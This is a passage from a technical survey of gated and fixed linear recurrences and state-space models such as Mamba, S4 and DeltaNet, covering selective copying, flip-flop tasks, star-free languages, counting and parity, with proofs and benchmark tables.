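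The S6 baseline also did poorly on handwritten digits read pixel by pixel, scoring 11%, about the level of guessing, against 81% for the Geometric SSM. When Zattra and colleagues fed digits row by row to a bare S6 layer, it scored 14%, while their simpler input-gated layer scored 95%. Some of the gap between the Geometric SSM and S6 probably comes from using S6 without the components that normally surround it.

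### Which parts of the gate matter

In Mamba, the input sets the step size Δ, the matrix B that writes into the state and the matrix C that reads it out. Gu and Dao switched on these three dependences separately in language models with about 350 million parameters and compared the models by perplexity (lower is better).

| Input-dependent parts | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 10.93 |
| B | 10.15 |
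| C | 9.98 |
| Δ | 9.81 |
| B and C | 9.12 |
| Δ, B and C | 8.71 |

Making Δ input-dependent gives the largest gain of any single parameter, though its lead over C is small. More surprisingly, making B and C input-dependent achieves about four fifths of the total improvement, even though the transition is fixed and every stored token fades at a constant rate. An input-dependent B amounts to a nonlinear map of each token before a fixed recurrence, and an input-dependent C to a multiplication after it. Perplexity averages over ordinary text, much of which the model may predict without holding a token through a long stretch of noise. Selective copying tests exactly that ability, but Gu and Dao did not repeat the ablation on that task.

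Input-dependent B and C also make a larger state worthwhile. Raising the state from 1 to 16 numbers per channel lowered perplexity from 9.73 to 8.71 when B and C depended on the input, but only from 9.88 to 9.81 when they did not.

Whether the gates are diagonal also affects selective-copying accuracy, at least in a single layer. In *Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks*, Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger (2026) split the state into small blocks and gave each block a dense input-dependent transition. Averaged over four versions of the task, accuracy was 0.835 with blocks of one number (the diagonal case), 0.964 with blocks of two and 0.996 with blocks of eight. Mamba2, a diagonal successor of Mamba, scored 0.812, DeltaNet 0.902 and the LSTM 1.000.

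A block of two can store two data tokens in separate places. For a data token x, the transition performs

(h₁, h₂) → (x, h₁)

and for noise it leaves both numbers alone. The sequence 3, 0, 0, 7 ends at (7, 3). Diagonal gates cannot move a value from one place to another, so a single diagonal layer has to pack tokens into the digits of its numbers, as in the earlier example, which is more sensitive to rounding.

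Results from a second design in the same study support this explanation. This design also stores several past values per channel, but it shifts them at every step, even when the input is noise, and only the newest value has input-dependent gates. Its accuracy stayed between 0.81 and 0.85 for every window size. Mixing isn't always necessary, however. On a recall task in which the model looks up a value by its key, the diagonal version scored 0.779 and blocks of two scored 1.000, but Mamba2 also scored 1.000.

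### SelectivBench

The tasks so far contain one kind of distractor and very little structure. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues, 2026) introduces a harder set, SelectivBench, built from artificial grammars, which are rules for which symbols may follow a given symbol. Several hidden states of the grammar share one visible symbol, much as one word can have several meanings. The model must identify the hidden state at every position, which it can infer only from the earlier symbols.

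In the basic task, the sequence contains only grammatical symbols. One variant inserts up to ten random noise vectors between symbols. Another inserts ordinary symbols that the grammar does not allow at that point, so the model needs the context to recognise a distractor. The last variant trains models on noise gaps of up to ten items and tests them on gaps of up to 100.

Each model had eight layers, and at least some designs included position-wise neural networks that could mix channels between recurrences. The models ranged from about 10 to 100 million parameters. The table gives the accuracy of the largest version of each.

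| Model | No distractors | Noise | Forbidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| GLA | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Mamba | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Mamba2 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gated DeltaProduct | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

DeltaNet's poor results show the value of rapid forgetting. Its transition removes what the state holds in one direction, chosen by the current token, and leaves the rest. It cannot clear the whole state at once, so noise accumulates. Gated DeltaNet adds a factor that shrinks the entire state, and accuracy with noise rises from 0.41 to 0.76. (Its state is also twice as large, which may account for part of the gain.)

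Bouhadjar and colleagues attribute the gap between GLA and the two Mambas to another feature, the link between forgetting and writing. Mamba controls both with a single number, so it writes more when it forgets more, while GLA controls them separately. GLA trails both Mambas by 0.13 to 0.17 on the task without distractors and the one with forbidden symbols, but roughly matches them on the one with noise. The explanation is plausible, but GLA's state was less than a third the size of Mamba's, and the experiment did not vary the two features independently.

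Mixing between channels inside the recurrence gave a less consistent advantage. The two gated Delta models, which mix channels, did better than the other recurrent models on noise, but Mamba and Mamba2, which are diagonal, did better with forbidden symbols. Bouhadjar and colleagues suggest that the position-wise networks between layers may already mix the channels. That would also explain why mixing inside the recurrence helped so clearly in the single layers of Dubinin and colleagues. The forbidden-symbol scores partly reflect generalisation, because distractors followed 10% of the symbols in training and all of them in the test.

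On the longer gaps, every model lost accuracy. The two gated Delta models kept the most, Mamba and DeltaNet did moderately well, Mamba2 dropped more steeply, and the transformer fell almost to chance. Bouhadjar and colleagues conclude that mixing between channels is crucial for this kind of generalisation. Gated DeltaNet's results support this, since it did better than Mamba2 with a smaller state and a similar forgetting gate. Mamba's lead over Mamba2 must have another cause, because neither mixes channels in its recurrence. The trained models included no fixed recurrence, so the benchmark cannot measure how much gating itself helps with gaps ten times longer than those in training.

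## Remembering the last value written

After an induction-head trigger, the recurrence has to hold one value until the next marked value replaces it. The flip-flop task, named after the one-bit memory circuit, tests only this ability. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) builds the task's strings from pairs of an instruction and a bit. A bit after w ("write") is stored, a bit after i ("ignore") has no effect, and a bit after r ("read") must equal the last bit written. The string w 0 i 1 i 0 r 0 is valid, but w 0 i 1 w 1 r 0 is not, because the last bit written was 1. Every string begins with a write, and the model has to predict each bit that follows an r.

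A first layer can merge each pair into one token, since it only has to look one step back. The merged token is +1 for writing a 1, −1 for writing a 0, and 0 for an ignored bit. The correct output is the last non-zero token.

### Keeping or overwriting

Consider a fixed recurrence with a single eigenvalue λ:

h_t = λ h_(t-1) + x_t

With λ = 1, ignored tokens leave the state unchanged, but the state also keeps every old write. The sequences +1, +1, −1 and −1, +1, +1 both produce a final state of 1, but their correct outputs are −1 and +1, so no readout can be right on both.

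With λ below 1, old writes fade and a new one can outweigh them. If the readout takes the sign of the state, the new write must be larger than all earlier writes combined, which add up to at most λ + λ² + … = λ/(1 − λ). This requires λ < 1/2. With λ = 0.9, the sequence +1, +1, −1 ends at 0.71, which has the wrong sign. But the same λ also shrinks the new write at every ignored token, so lowering λ to erase old writes faster also makes the latest one fade faster.

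The next table uses λ = 1/3. The gated recurrence has a gate of 0 for writes and 1 for ignored tokens.

| Token | Fixed state, λ = 1/3 | Gated state |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 1.333 | 1 |
| −1 | −0.556 | −1 |
| 0 | −0.185 | −1 |
| 0 | −0.062 | −1 |
| +1 | 0.979 | 1 |

The sign of the fixed recurrence's state is right at every step. If the last write was k steps ago, it contributes 3^(−k) in size, and all earlier writes together contribute less than half as much, so they cannot change the sign. A fixed recurrence with a sign readout therefore solves the task at every length if the arithmetic is exact.

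Computer arithmetic has a smallest positive number, about 6 × 10^(−8) in the standard 16-bit floating-point format and 1.4 × 10^(−45) in the 32-bit one. A state that starts at 1 survives 15 ignored tokens in 16 bits and 94 in 32 bits, and then rounds to 0. Some hardware rounds even the smallest representable numbers to 0, which reduces these counts to 8 and 79. The readout also has to distinguish 10^(−45) from −10^(−45). With only eight bits after the binary point, an example Sarrof and colleagues use, the sign is lost after five steps.

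The limit comes from the range of the exponent, not from the number of digits. If the number of exponent bits grew with the logarithm of the input length, the sign would survive at every length. Any proof that fixed recurrences fail at this task therefore has to assume fixed precision. A gate of exactly 0 or 1 avoids the problem in any number format, because multiplying by 1 changes nothing.

### Two gated layers

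Sarrof and colleagues prove that two gated layers can model the original flip-flop strings, with instructions and bits as separate tokens, of every length at fixed precision. The first layer stores the last instruction. Its gate is 0 for w, i and r, so each instruction replaces the one before it, and 1 for the bits. It also passes on the current token, so when a bit arrives, the second layer receives both the bit and its instruction. The second layer's gate is 0 if the instruction was w, so the bit replaces the stored one, and 1 otherwise.

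| Token | Last instruction (lower layer) | Gate (upper layer) | Stored bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | w | 1 | none |
| 1 | w | 0 | 1 |
| i | i | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | i | 1 | 1 |
| w | w | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | w | 0 | 0 |
| r | r | 1 | 0 |

The model then predicts 0, the stored bit. To hold one of |Q| possible values, such a layer needs about log₂|Q| numbers for a binary code, plus one that always equals 1 to prevent division by zero in the normalisation after the recurrence. Every state stays within fixed bounds, so the readout can recover the code as easily after a million tokens as after ten.

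The lower layer only looks back one token, and a short convolution can do the same. In *mGRADE*, Torchet, Metzner and colleagues (2025) use one in a small model for devices with little memory. They prove that a single layer, a convolution followed by a gated recurrence, can model flip-flop strings.

### Star-free languages

Flip-flops are also enough to build every star-free language. Sarrof and colleagues use this to prove their main theorem, that SSMs with diagonal, non-negative gates can model a regular language at fixed precision if and only if it is star-free. These SSMs include Mamba, Griffin and gated linear attention.

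The name comes from the notation for patterns, in which a star means "repeat any number of times". A star-free language can be described without the star, using only single symbols, concatenation and the operations "and", "or" and "not". For example, the language made up of the empty string, 10, 1010, 101010 and so on is star-free, because it contains exactly the empty string and the strings that begin with 1, end with 0 and contain neither 00 nor 11.

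The constructive half of the proof uses the Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965, which states that a cascade of two kinds of simple machine, flip-flops and machines whose inputs only permute their states, can simulate any finite automaton. In a cascade, each machine reads the input together with the states of the machines below it. By a theorem of Schützenberger, flip-flops alone are enough for star-free languages.

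Two flip-flops recognise strings of repeated 10s. One stores the last symbol. The other switches permanently to "broken" if the string starts with 0 or if a new symbol equals the stored one. A non-empty string belongs to the language if it ends in 0 and the second flip-flop is not "broken".

Each flip-flop becomes a gated layer. Between two of them, the construction inserts a layer that recovers the lower machine's previous state, because the upper machine needs the state from before the current symbol. A cascade of n flip-flops thus takes 2n − 1 layers. The inserted layer is a fixed recurrence with factor 1/4. For a sequence of bits a_t, its state is

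a_t + a_(t-1)/4 + a_(t-2)/16 + …

Bits older than the previous one contribute at most 1/12 in total. The terms after a_t therefore sum to between 0 and 1/12 if the previous bit was 0 and between 1/4 and 1/3 if it was 1, and a readout of limited precision can tell these ranges apart. A factor of 1/2 would not work, because the binary numbers 0.0111… and 0.1000… come arbitrarily close. Fading does no harm because the layer has to remember only one step.

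For the other half of the theorem, Sarrof and colleagues use the fact that in any regular language that isn't star-free, some strings belong or not depending on how often a block repeats, modulo some number. Under a repeated block, a component with a non-negative gate moves in one direction, so its output eventually stops changing and the count is lost. (The section on odd and even numbers returns to this argument.)

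Sarrof and colleagues prove this for particular normalisation and output layers. Alsmann and colleagues give a proof for the strings of even length that doesn't depend on the output layers, and Nowak and colleagues prove the upper limit for standard floating-point numbers. Both of these proofs use the fact that a non-negative gate never reverses the order of two states, even after rounding. Repeatedly applying such a map on a finite ordered set eventually settles on a constant value instead of cycling. The theorem depends on this ordering. Nowak and colleagues show that non-negative gates can count modulo powers of two when integers wrap around to 0 on overflow.

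### "a has held since b"

The star-free theorem describes gated recurrences only. Alsmann and colleagues, in work presented at ICLR 2026, also ask which languages fixed recurrences can recognise. They describe languages by formulas about the past, built from three operators:

- Y φ: φ held at the previous position.
- P φ: φ held at some position so far.
- φ S ψ ("φ since ψ"): ψ held at some position, and φ has held at every position after it.

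In their construction, every part of a formula gets its own state component, which is 1 at the positions where that part is true. A formula needs as many layers as its operators are nested deep. The operators translate into these recurrences, where [φ] is 1 if φ holds at the current position and 0 otherwise:

Y φ: h_t = h_(t-1)/4 + [φ]

P φ: h_t = h_(t-1) + [φ]

φ S ψ: h_t = [φ] h_(t-1) + [ψ]

For P, the readout checks whether the count is at least 1. For Y, it uses the same separation of ranges as before. Both recurrences are fixed, but the one for S multiplies the old state by the truth value of φ at the current position, so that factor has to change with the input. On the string b a a c a, the state for a S b is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, because c multiplies the old state by 0 and writes nothing.

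The results form a hierarchy. The table lists what each kind of model can recognise at fixed precision.

| Recurrence | Formulas it can recognise |
|---|---|
| Diagonal gated | Y, P and S (exactly the star-free languages, if gates are non-negative) |
| Fixed | at least Y and P, plus the position modulo any number |
| Some layers gated and diagonal, others fixed | at least Y, P and S, plus the position modulo any number |
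| Dense gated | every regular language |

At log precision, the first three rows also gain comparisons between counts. The row for fixed recurrences is only a lower bound, so it may be possible to add S to it, but Alsmann and colleagues conjecture that no fixed SSM at fixed precision can recognise a S b over the symbols a, b and c. This language contains the strings whose last symbol other than a is b. Recognising it is the merged form of the flip-flop task, with b as +1, c as −1 and a as 0.

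They offer two long strings as a candidate counterexample to any proposed fixed model: a^n (c a^n b a^n)^m, which belongs to the language, and a^n (b a^n c a^n)^m, which does not. The strings defeat a single diagonal fixed layer. If n is large, every component that fades has lost the b's and c's by the end. A component with eigenvalue 1 ends with the same total for both strings, because they contain the same letters in a different order. A component that rotates also ends with the same total if n + 1 is a multiple of its period.

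Alsmann and colleagues give two reasons why this is not a proof. The components of a fixed recurrence can interact if the matrix is dense, so one can't analyse them separately as in the diagonal gated case. Rounding also makes addition depend on the order of the terms, and a sum that overflows stays at the largest number the format can hold, which is difficult to describe mathematically.

### Erasing by overflow

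No published work appears to have proved or refuted the conjecture. The closest later result, by Nowak and colleagues, concerns the second difficulty, though they don't mention the conjecture. They study integer arithmetic that caps each result at a limit, as low-precision hardware often does. Suppose the limits are −127 and 127, and the processor subtracts 127 from a number, caps the result and adds 127 back. Then 5 becomes −122 and returns to 5, but −5 becomes −127 and returns as 0. This turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, as the nonlinear function in many neural networks does. Nowak and colleagues conclude that an update written as fixed and linear can simulate any finite automaton if the processor caps the intermediate sums.

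A similar trick solves a S b. Let two state components p and q both hold 127 after a b, −127 after a c and 0 after an a, and let a third follow

s_t = s_(t-1) + p_(t-1) + q_(t-1)

The step after a b adds 127 twice, which takes s to 127 from anywhere in the range. The step after a c takes s to −127, and the step after an a leaves s unchanged. The readout uses the current symbol if it is b or c, and the sign of s if it is a. The transition matrix is fixed and s does not decay, so the rule works for inputs of any length.

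Alsmann and colleagues assume that overflow is capped in this way, so the construction seems to be a counterexample to the conjecture as they state it, with overflow acting as the missing gate. This holds provided that the processor adds p and q to s one after the other or caps only the final sum. If it added p to q first and capped that sum at 127, it could move s only from −127 to 0. The conjecture may still be true for updates in which rounding and overflow never erase anything, but that version has no proof yet.

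Torchet and colleagues go further than the conjecture and say that time-invariant SSMs cannot model flip-flop at all. This claim is too strong without a condition on the arithmetic, because in exact arithmetic the sign of the state with factor 1/3 gives the right answer at every length.

### Flip-flop experiments

Sarrof and colleagues trained a one-layer Mamba with 16 channels on the flip-flop data of Liu and colleagues. In the training data, 80% of instructions were ignores, 10% were writes and 10% were reads. A second test set had 98% ignores and 1% writes. They counted a string as correct only if the model got every read right.

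Mamba reached zero error on both test sets after about 1,400 training steps. In the original experiments of Liu and colleagues, an LSTM took 500 steps, and transformers still made occasional mistakes after 10,000 steps. A hundred instructions take up 200 tokens, more than twice the distance that a factor of 1/3 can bridge in 32-bit arithmetic. The theorem uses two layers, and Sarrof and colleagues suspect that Mamba's built-in convolution took the place of the lower layer.

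A later test found weaker generalisation. In *The UNDO Flip-Flop*, Zhou (2026) trained Mamba-2 on strings of 1 to 50 tokens until it got all of them right, then tested it on strings of 51 to 100. It scored 96.25% with one layer and 99.05% with two. Zhou takes this as evidence that Mamba-2's simpler gates, which share one decay rate within each group of channels, don't noticeably hurt its performance on this task.

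Zhou then added an "undo" instruction, which removes the last write and restores the value before it. A gate of 0 erases the old value permanently, so one flip-flop is no longer enough. If the number of writes that can be undone is limited, one layer can track the depth, which is the number of writes minus undos, and the next can keep a separate flip-flop for each depth. For the writes 1, 0, 1 and one undo, the flip-flops hold 1, 0 and 1, the depth falls from 3 to 2, and the model reads the 0 at depth 2. Sarrof and colleagues use this construction for nested brackets of limited depth, which also form a star-free language. In their experiment with eight types of bracket and nesting up to depth 10, two-layer Mambas trained on strings of up to 700 tokens were almost perfect on strings of 700 to 1,400.

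Mamba-2 did worse on the undo task. The two-layer model scored 98.55% on strings of up to 50 tokens and 87.35% on strings of 51 to 100, and the one-layer model scored 95.95% and 79.10%. In a harder test within the training length, each string contained 11 writes in a row, then 10 undos, then ignored tokens and one read. The two-layer model scored 41.10%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Zhou concludes that the model had learned to flip the current bit at each undo instead of looking up the old one. The evidence for this is mixed. Of the 552 strings the model got right, only 38% had answers that were sensitive to values the undos had already discarded. If the written bits were random, pure flipping would also score about 50% on the harder test, because ten flips return the last bit written, which matches the first one half the time. Zhou also notes that Mamba-2's shared decay rates may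 make the depth-by-depth solution impossible, in which case the failure would be one of expressivity, not learnability.

### The 27-language test

Sarrof and colleagues tested the star-free theorem on 27 formal languages, which Bhattamishra and colleagues had collected in 2020 to compare transformers with recurrent networks. Nine are counter languages, which need an unlimited count and are covered in the next section. The other 18 are regular, and 11 of those are star-free.

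For most languages, the training set had about 10,000 strings, each 1 to 50 symbols long. There were two test sets of about 2,000 strings each, one with strings of 1 to 50 symbols and the other with strings of 51 to 100. At every position, the model had to predict all the symbols that could come next, including the end of the string. A string counted as correct only if every position was right, so random guessing scores almost zero. Sarrof and colleagues tried Mambas with one to three layers and widths from 16 to 256, and chose the settings that did best on the test set with shorter strings.

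The table gives accuracy in per cent for three-layer Mambas and for the transformers of the 2020 study. D₄ and D₁₂ are languages of nested a–b pairs with depth up to 4 and 12 respectively.

| Language | Star-free | Mamba, 1–50 | Mamba, 51–100 | Transformer, 1–50 | Transformer, 51–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 0 followed only by 2s | yes | 100 | 100 | 100 | 68.7 |
| D₄ | yes | 100 | 100 | 90.2 | 3.3 |
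| D₁₂ | yes | 99.99 | 99.85 | 95.2 | 1.5 |
| Even number of 1s | no | 91.2 | 16.7 | 68.7 | 0 |
| Even number of a's, (aa)* | no | 4.2 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Repeated abab | no | 0 | 0 | 100 | 2.5 |
| No odd run of 1s directly before an odd run of 0s | no | 60.9 | 29.4 | 75.4 | 10.8 |
| Difference between 0s and 1s divisible by 3 | no | 54.6 | 0.04 | 88.8 | 0 |

On ten of the eleven star-free languages, Mamba scored 100% at both lengths, even with one layer. The exception, D₁₂, needed more layers, with scores on the longer strings of 93.35% for one layer, 95.55% for two and 99.85% for three. On the longer strings of the seven other regular languages, Mamba never exceeded 30%, and on five of them it scored zero or close to it. Using up to 12 layers hardly helped. LSTMs solved all 27 languages.

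The results at lengths 51 to 100 agree closely with the theorem. The theorem doesn't explain the low scores on short strings, because it rules out only a single set of weights that works at every length. Suitable weights exist for strings of up to 50 symbols, but training didn't find them. Some of these languages also provide few examples to learn from. Up to length 50, there are only 25 non-empty even-length strings of a's and 12 strings of repeated abab. Transformers fitted these short strings perfectly but failed on longer ones, so they probably learned something specific to the training lengths.

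Neither these tests nor Zhou's included a fixed recurrence, and I found no published flip-flop experiment that did. The closest evidence is Gu and Dao's selective-copying experiment, in which S4 did far worse than a gated recurrence. But that task also requires remembering several values in order, so it doesn't isolate overwriting.

Adding S4 or LRU to the existing flip-flop tests might not settle the matter. The strings have at most 100 tokens, so nearly every gap between a write and a read is shorter than 94 steps, which is how long repeated multiplication by 1/3 stays above zero in 32-bit arithmetic. A fixed recurrence could therefore in principle score almost perfectly. A clearer test would use gaps of several hundred tokens, or 16-bit arithmetic, where the product stays above zero for only 15 steps.

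## Counting without an upper limit

A flip-flop stores one of a fixed set of values, so its state never has to grow, but a count can grow without limit. The standard example is the language a^n b^n c^n, whose strings consist of n a's, then n b's, then n c's (abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc and so on). By the last a, a model's state must record how many there were, and n can be any whole number. A finite automaton cannot recognise this language, even with a stack added, but it can with two counters.

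### Two running totals

Let the first state number be the a's minus the b's so far, and the second the b's minus the c's. Each letter then adds a fixed pair of numbers:

a: (1, 0)  b: (−1, 1)  c: (0, −1)

Let x_t be a vector with a 1 in the place that belongs to the current letter and zeros elsewhere. The update is

h_t = h_(t-1) + B x_t

where the three pairs are the columns of B. This is a fixed linear recurrence with both eigenvalues equal to 1. What it adds depends on the letter, but what it does to the old state does not, so counting needs no gate.

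| Letter | a's minus b's | b's minus c's | What may come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | a or b |
| a | 2 | 0 | a or b |
| b | 1 | 1 | b |
| b | 0 | 2 | c |
| c | 0 | 1 | c |
| c | 0 | 0 | end |

The readout can compute the last column from the current letter and whether each counter is zero. After a b, for example, the next letter must be b if the first counter is above 0 and c if it is 0.

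The counters do not check the order of the letters, because a sum is the same in any order, so cba and abcabc also end at (0, 0). Sarrof and colleagues' construction predicts the next symbol and assumes that the string so far is valid. To reject invalid strings, one more layer checks each letter against those allowed after the previous position. In abcabc, only the end may follow the first c, so the second a is an error.

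Alsmann and colleagues instead write the order as a logical formula, under which no a comes after a b or c, and no b comes after a c. Checking this also requires only counting. A first layer counts the b's and c's so far, and its readout marks every letter that breaks the rule. A second layer counts the marks, and abcabc, for example, gets two. The model accepts a string if it has no marks and both counters end at 0. Every eigenvalue is 1, so a fixed recurrence with two layers recognises the whole language.

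### The counting theorems

Sarrof and colleagues prove that one diagonal layer with every gate set to 1 can predict the next symbol, at every length, for a^n b^n c^n and for its two-letter and four-letter versions. The theorem also covers balanced brackets, interleaved brackets of several kinds where each kind must balance separately, and Boolean expressions with the operator written first, where the counter tracks how many arguments are still missing. The theorem relies on their precision convention, which lets whole numbers grow without limit.

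Alsmann and colleagues get a more general result at log precision. Their formulas can compare weighted counts with a constant, as in "the number of a's minus the number of b's is 0", and what they count can itself be defined by a formula. Diagonal gated and fixed recurrences can each evaluate these comparisons as well as the operators they handle at fixed precision. The formula for a^n b^n c^n needs only P, so both results cover it.

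At fixed precision, no recurrence of either kind can recognise the language a^n b^n c^n. If the state can take only S different values, then two of the first S + 1 strings a, aa, aaa and so on must lead to the same state. Call their lengths i and j. When b^i c^i follows, the model gives the same answer for both strings, although only the one with i a's belongs to the language.

In practice, a counter that reaches the limit stops increasing. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. In the 16-bit format, this happens at 2,048.

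### Weights that have to be exact

A gate slightly below 1 does little harm in the flip-flop task but much more in counting. With a factor of 0.999, a stored flip-flop value of 1 decays to 0.37 after a thousand ignored tokens, but its sign is still right.

El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, make this precise for a fixed recurrence with a single number. An opening bracket adds p, a closing bracket adds q, and each step multiplies the old state by λ. The state must end at 0 exactly when the two kinds of bracket are equally frequent. Short strings settle the weights:

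- "()" must end at 0, so q = −λp.
- "(())" then ends at λp(λ² − 1), which is 0 only if λ is 1, −1 or 0.
- λ = −1 would also send "((" to 0, and λ = 0 would send ")" to 0.

So λ must be exactly 1 and q must be exactly −p, and these two conditions are also sufficient.

If λ is a little below 1, the state after n opening and n closing brackets, with p = 1 and q = −1, is

−(1 − λ^n)² / (1 − λ)

For short strings the error is close to −(1 − λ)n², so doubling the length multiplies it by about four. With λ = 0.999 its magnitude is 0.10 at n = 10, 0.61 at n = 25 and 2.4 at n = 50. A readout that rounds the state to the nearest whole number gets the final count right up to n = 22 and wrong for every larger n.

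El-Naggar and colleagues trained such recurrences to classify bracket strings by whether they had more opening brackets, more closing brackets or equal numbers of each. Models with a constant term in the update, trained on strings of eight brackets, scored 100% at that length, 95.9% on average at 20 brackets and 76.5% at 50. Training on longer strings brought the weights closer to the two conditions, but the models did not fully meet them.

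Many gated models make exact counting even harder. Mamba links forgetting to writing, so a layer that forgets almost nothing also writes almost nothing, and its readout has to magnify very small steps. Griffin scales its increment by √(1 − a²), which likewise goes to 0 as the gate a approaches 1. *Counting in Language with RNNs* (2018) suggested that this coupling may be why the GRU counts worse than the LSTM, which has separate gates for forgetting and writing. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) found that trained LSTMs use individual state components as counters, though their counts are slightly off.

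### The nine counter languages

Nine of the 27 languages on which Sarrof and colleagues tested Mamba require counting without an upper limit. These nine had a third test set, with strings of 101 to 150 symbols. Training strings again had at most 50 symbols. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three-layer Mambas and for the transformers of the 2020 study.

| Language | Mamba, 1–50 | Mamba, 51–100 | Mamba, 101–150 | Transformer, 51–100 | Transformer, 101–150 |
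|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets | 100 | 54.0 | 10.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Two kinds, interleaved | 100 | 65.5 | 9.7 | 100 | 93.0 |
| Four kinds, interleaved | 100 | 56.2 | 7.8 | 100 | 98.8 |
| Six kinds, interleaved | 100 | 59.6 | 9.9 | 99.9 | 94.0 |
| Boolean, up to 3 arguments | 100 | 73.5 | 8.6 | 100 | 99.8 |
| Boolean, up to 5 arguments | 99.3 | 60.7 | 6.3 | 99.8 | 99.0 |
| a^n b^n | 100 | 21.3 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
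| a^n b^n c^n | 100 | 5.1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| a^n b^n c^n d^n | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 99.4 |

Depth made no consistent difference. On balanced brackets of 51 to 100 symbols, Mamba scored 62.6% with one layer and 49.1% with two.

These are failures of length generalisation, not of expressivity. The theorem guarantees that some weights are correct at every length, but training found different weights, which score well on short strings and fail on longer strings.

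Sarrof and colleagues note that a computer with a limited range of numbers can count only up to a bound, and they connect this to Mamba's poor extrapolation. Range cannot be the direct cause here, because no count in a string of 150 symbols exceeds 150, and even 16-bit floating-point numbers can represent every integer up to 2,048 exactly. Their other explanation fits better. The star-free constructions keep every state within fixed limits, whereas the counting construction needs states that grow with the count. On a longer string, the readout therefore receives values that did not occur in training.

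The pattern within the table supports this. Training strings of the form a^n b^n stop at n = 25, so every test string with more than 50 symbols pushes the counter past anything in training. A random string of 100 brackets may never nest more than 25 deep, which could explain the intermediate scores on the bracket languages. (The three worst languages also had the fewest training strings, with only 25, 16 and 12 possible strings of up to 50 symbols.)

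The closest comparison between growing and bounded states comes from D₁₂, the star-free language of balanced brackets nested at most 12 deep. Three-layer Mambas scored 99.85% on D₁₂ strings of 51 to 100 symbols, against 54.0% when nesting had no limit. The training strings also differed, so the limit may not account for the whole gap.

### Reading a growing state

Normalisation makes counting harder. In the layers that Sarrof and colleagues analyse, the model divides the state vector by its overall size before the readout. In their proof, they handle this for a single counter h by storing h, h + 1 and h − 1. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change signs, so the readout can still distinguish negative, zero and positive counts, however large the count is.

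When one vector holds two counters, normalisation can shrink the smaller one almost to 0. Just before the last b of a^n b^n c^n, the state is (1, n − 1), and after that b it is (0, n). Dividing (1, n − 1) by its Euclidean norm leaves the first counter at about 0.07 for n = 16, the largest n in training, and at about 0.03 for n = 33. The readout has to distinguish this value from 0, which gets harder as n grows. Passing each counter through a bounded function before the division solves the problem, but training has to find that solution. Transformers can represent these languages with bounded values. For instance, an attention layer can average the +1s and −1s of a bracket string instead of summing them.

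Chang and Bisk (2024), in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively*, compared fixed and gated recurrences directly. Their models output a running count at each position and trained on sequences with counts or lengths up to 50. The test scores cover only positions 51 to 100. Three of the tasks were:

- **Helper token:** training shows a second symbol up to 100 times, but the main one at most 50 times.
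- **Shifted start:** the sequence opens with a number, and the model counts on from there. Training includes totals up to 100, but never more than 50 steps.
- **Selective counting:** the sequence mixes ten symbols, and the model gives the number of times the current one has appeared. No symbol appears more than ten times, even in the longer test sequences.

The table gives the best accuracy of five training runs, in per cent, for models with one, two and four layers.

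| Task | S4 (fixed) | Mamba (gated) | RWKV-v6 (gated) | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper token | 100, 100, 100 | 15.5, 12.1, 76.5 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Shifted start | 96.3, 100, 100 | 7.8, 99.9, 97.5 | 29.4, 30.8, 93.8 | 100, 100, 100 |
| Selective counting | 59.3, 66.7, 72.9 | 99.8, 96.6, 97.0 | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 100, 100 |

The gated models' best scores overstate how well they usually did. Over five runs, the four-layer Mamba with a helper token had a best score of 76.5% but a median of 37.0%, and the one-layer RWKV-v6 had a best score of 100% but a median of 0%.

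S4 extrapolated better than Mamba on the first two tasks and was the most reliable of the three newer models on these tasks, even though its state transition is the least flexible of all. This does not fit Chang and Bisk's suspicion that newer recurrences count badly because their state transitions are less flexible than those of classical networks. Gating itself is also unlikely to explain the difference between S4 and Mamba. Each sequence repeats a single symbol, so the gates in Mamba's first layer soon settle at a constant value and the layer acts as a fixed recurrence. The difference may come from S4's complex eigenvalues and special starting matrix, or from Mamba's link between forgetting and writing, but the experiment did not separate them.

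The ranking reverses on selective counting, where Mamba extrapolates well. A fixed recurrence can keep ten totals, but its readout must pick the total for the current symbol. Mamba can do this directly because its output matrix depends on the input. Mamba's good extrapolation also fits the explanation based on growing states, because the sequence doubles in length while every count stays within the training range.

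Evidence from language models suggests that a large state is harmful mainly when it is unlike the states the model was trained on. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu found that in a Mamba-2 with 130 million parameters, the spread of the state's values almost doubled between position 2,048, the training length, and position 8,192. They then trained the model a little further, starting each sequence from the final state of another. The retrained model stayed accurate on long texts, even though its state was larger than before at almost every position.

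Another remedy is to keep the state small, as *SANE* (2026) does for relatives of DeltaNet whose state otherwise grows without limit on very long texts. A counter that stores its count as the size of its state can't use this remedy, because shrinking the state would change the count. It can still be trained from larger states, and the shifted-start task does something similar by starting the count above zero. Training on that task was enough for S4 with any number of layers, but not for a one-layer Mamba.

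## Telling odd from even

A counter grows with its input, but a model can track whether a count is odd or even with one bit. Two similar tasks test this ability. One asks whether a string has even length, and the other, parity, asks whether a bit string contains an even number of 1s. For example, the string 1 0 1 0 0 has odd length but an even number of 1s. In the even-length task the bit flips at every token, so the answer depends only on position, while in parity it flips only at 1s.

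A state of one number can solve either task. It starts at 1, the recurrence only multiplies it, and its sign is positive for even and negative for odd.

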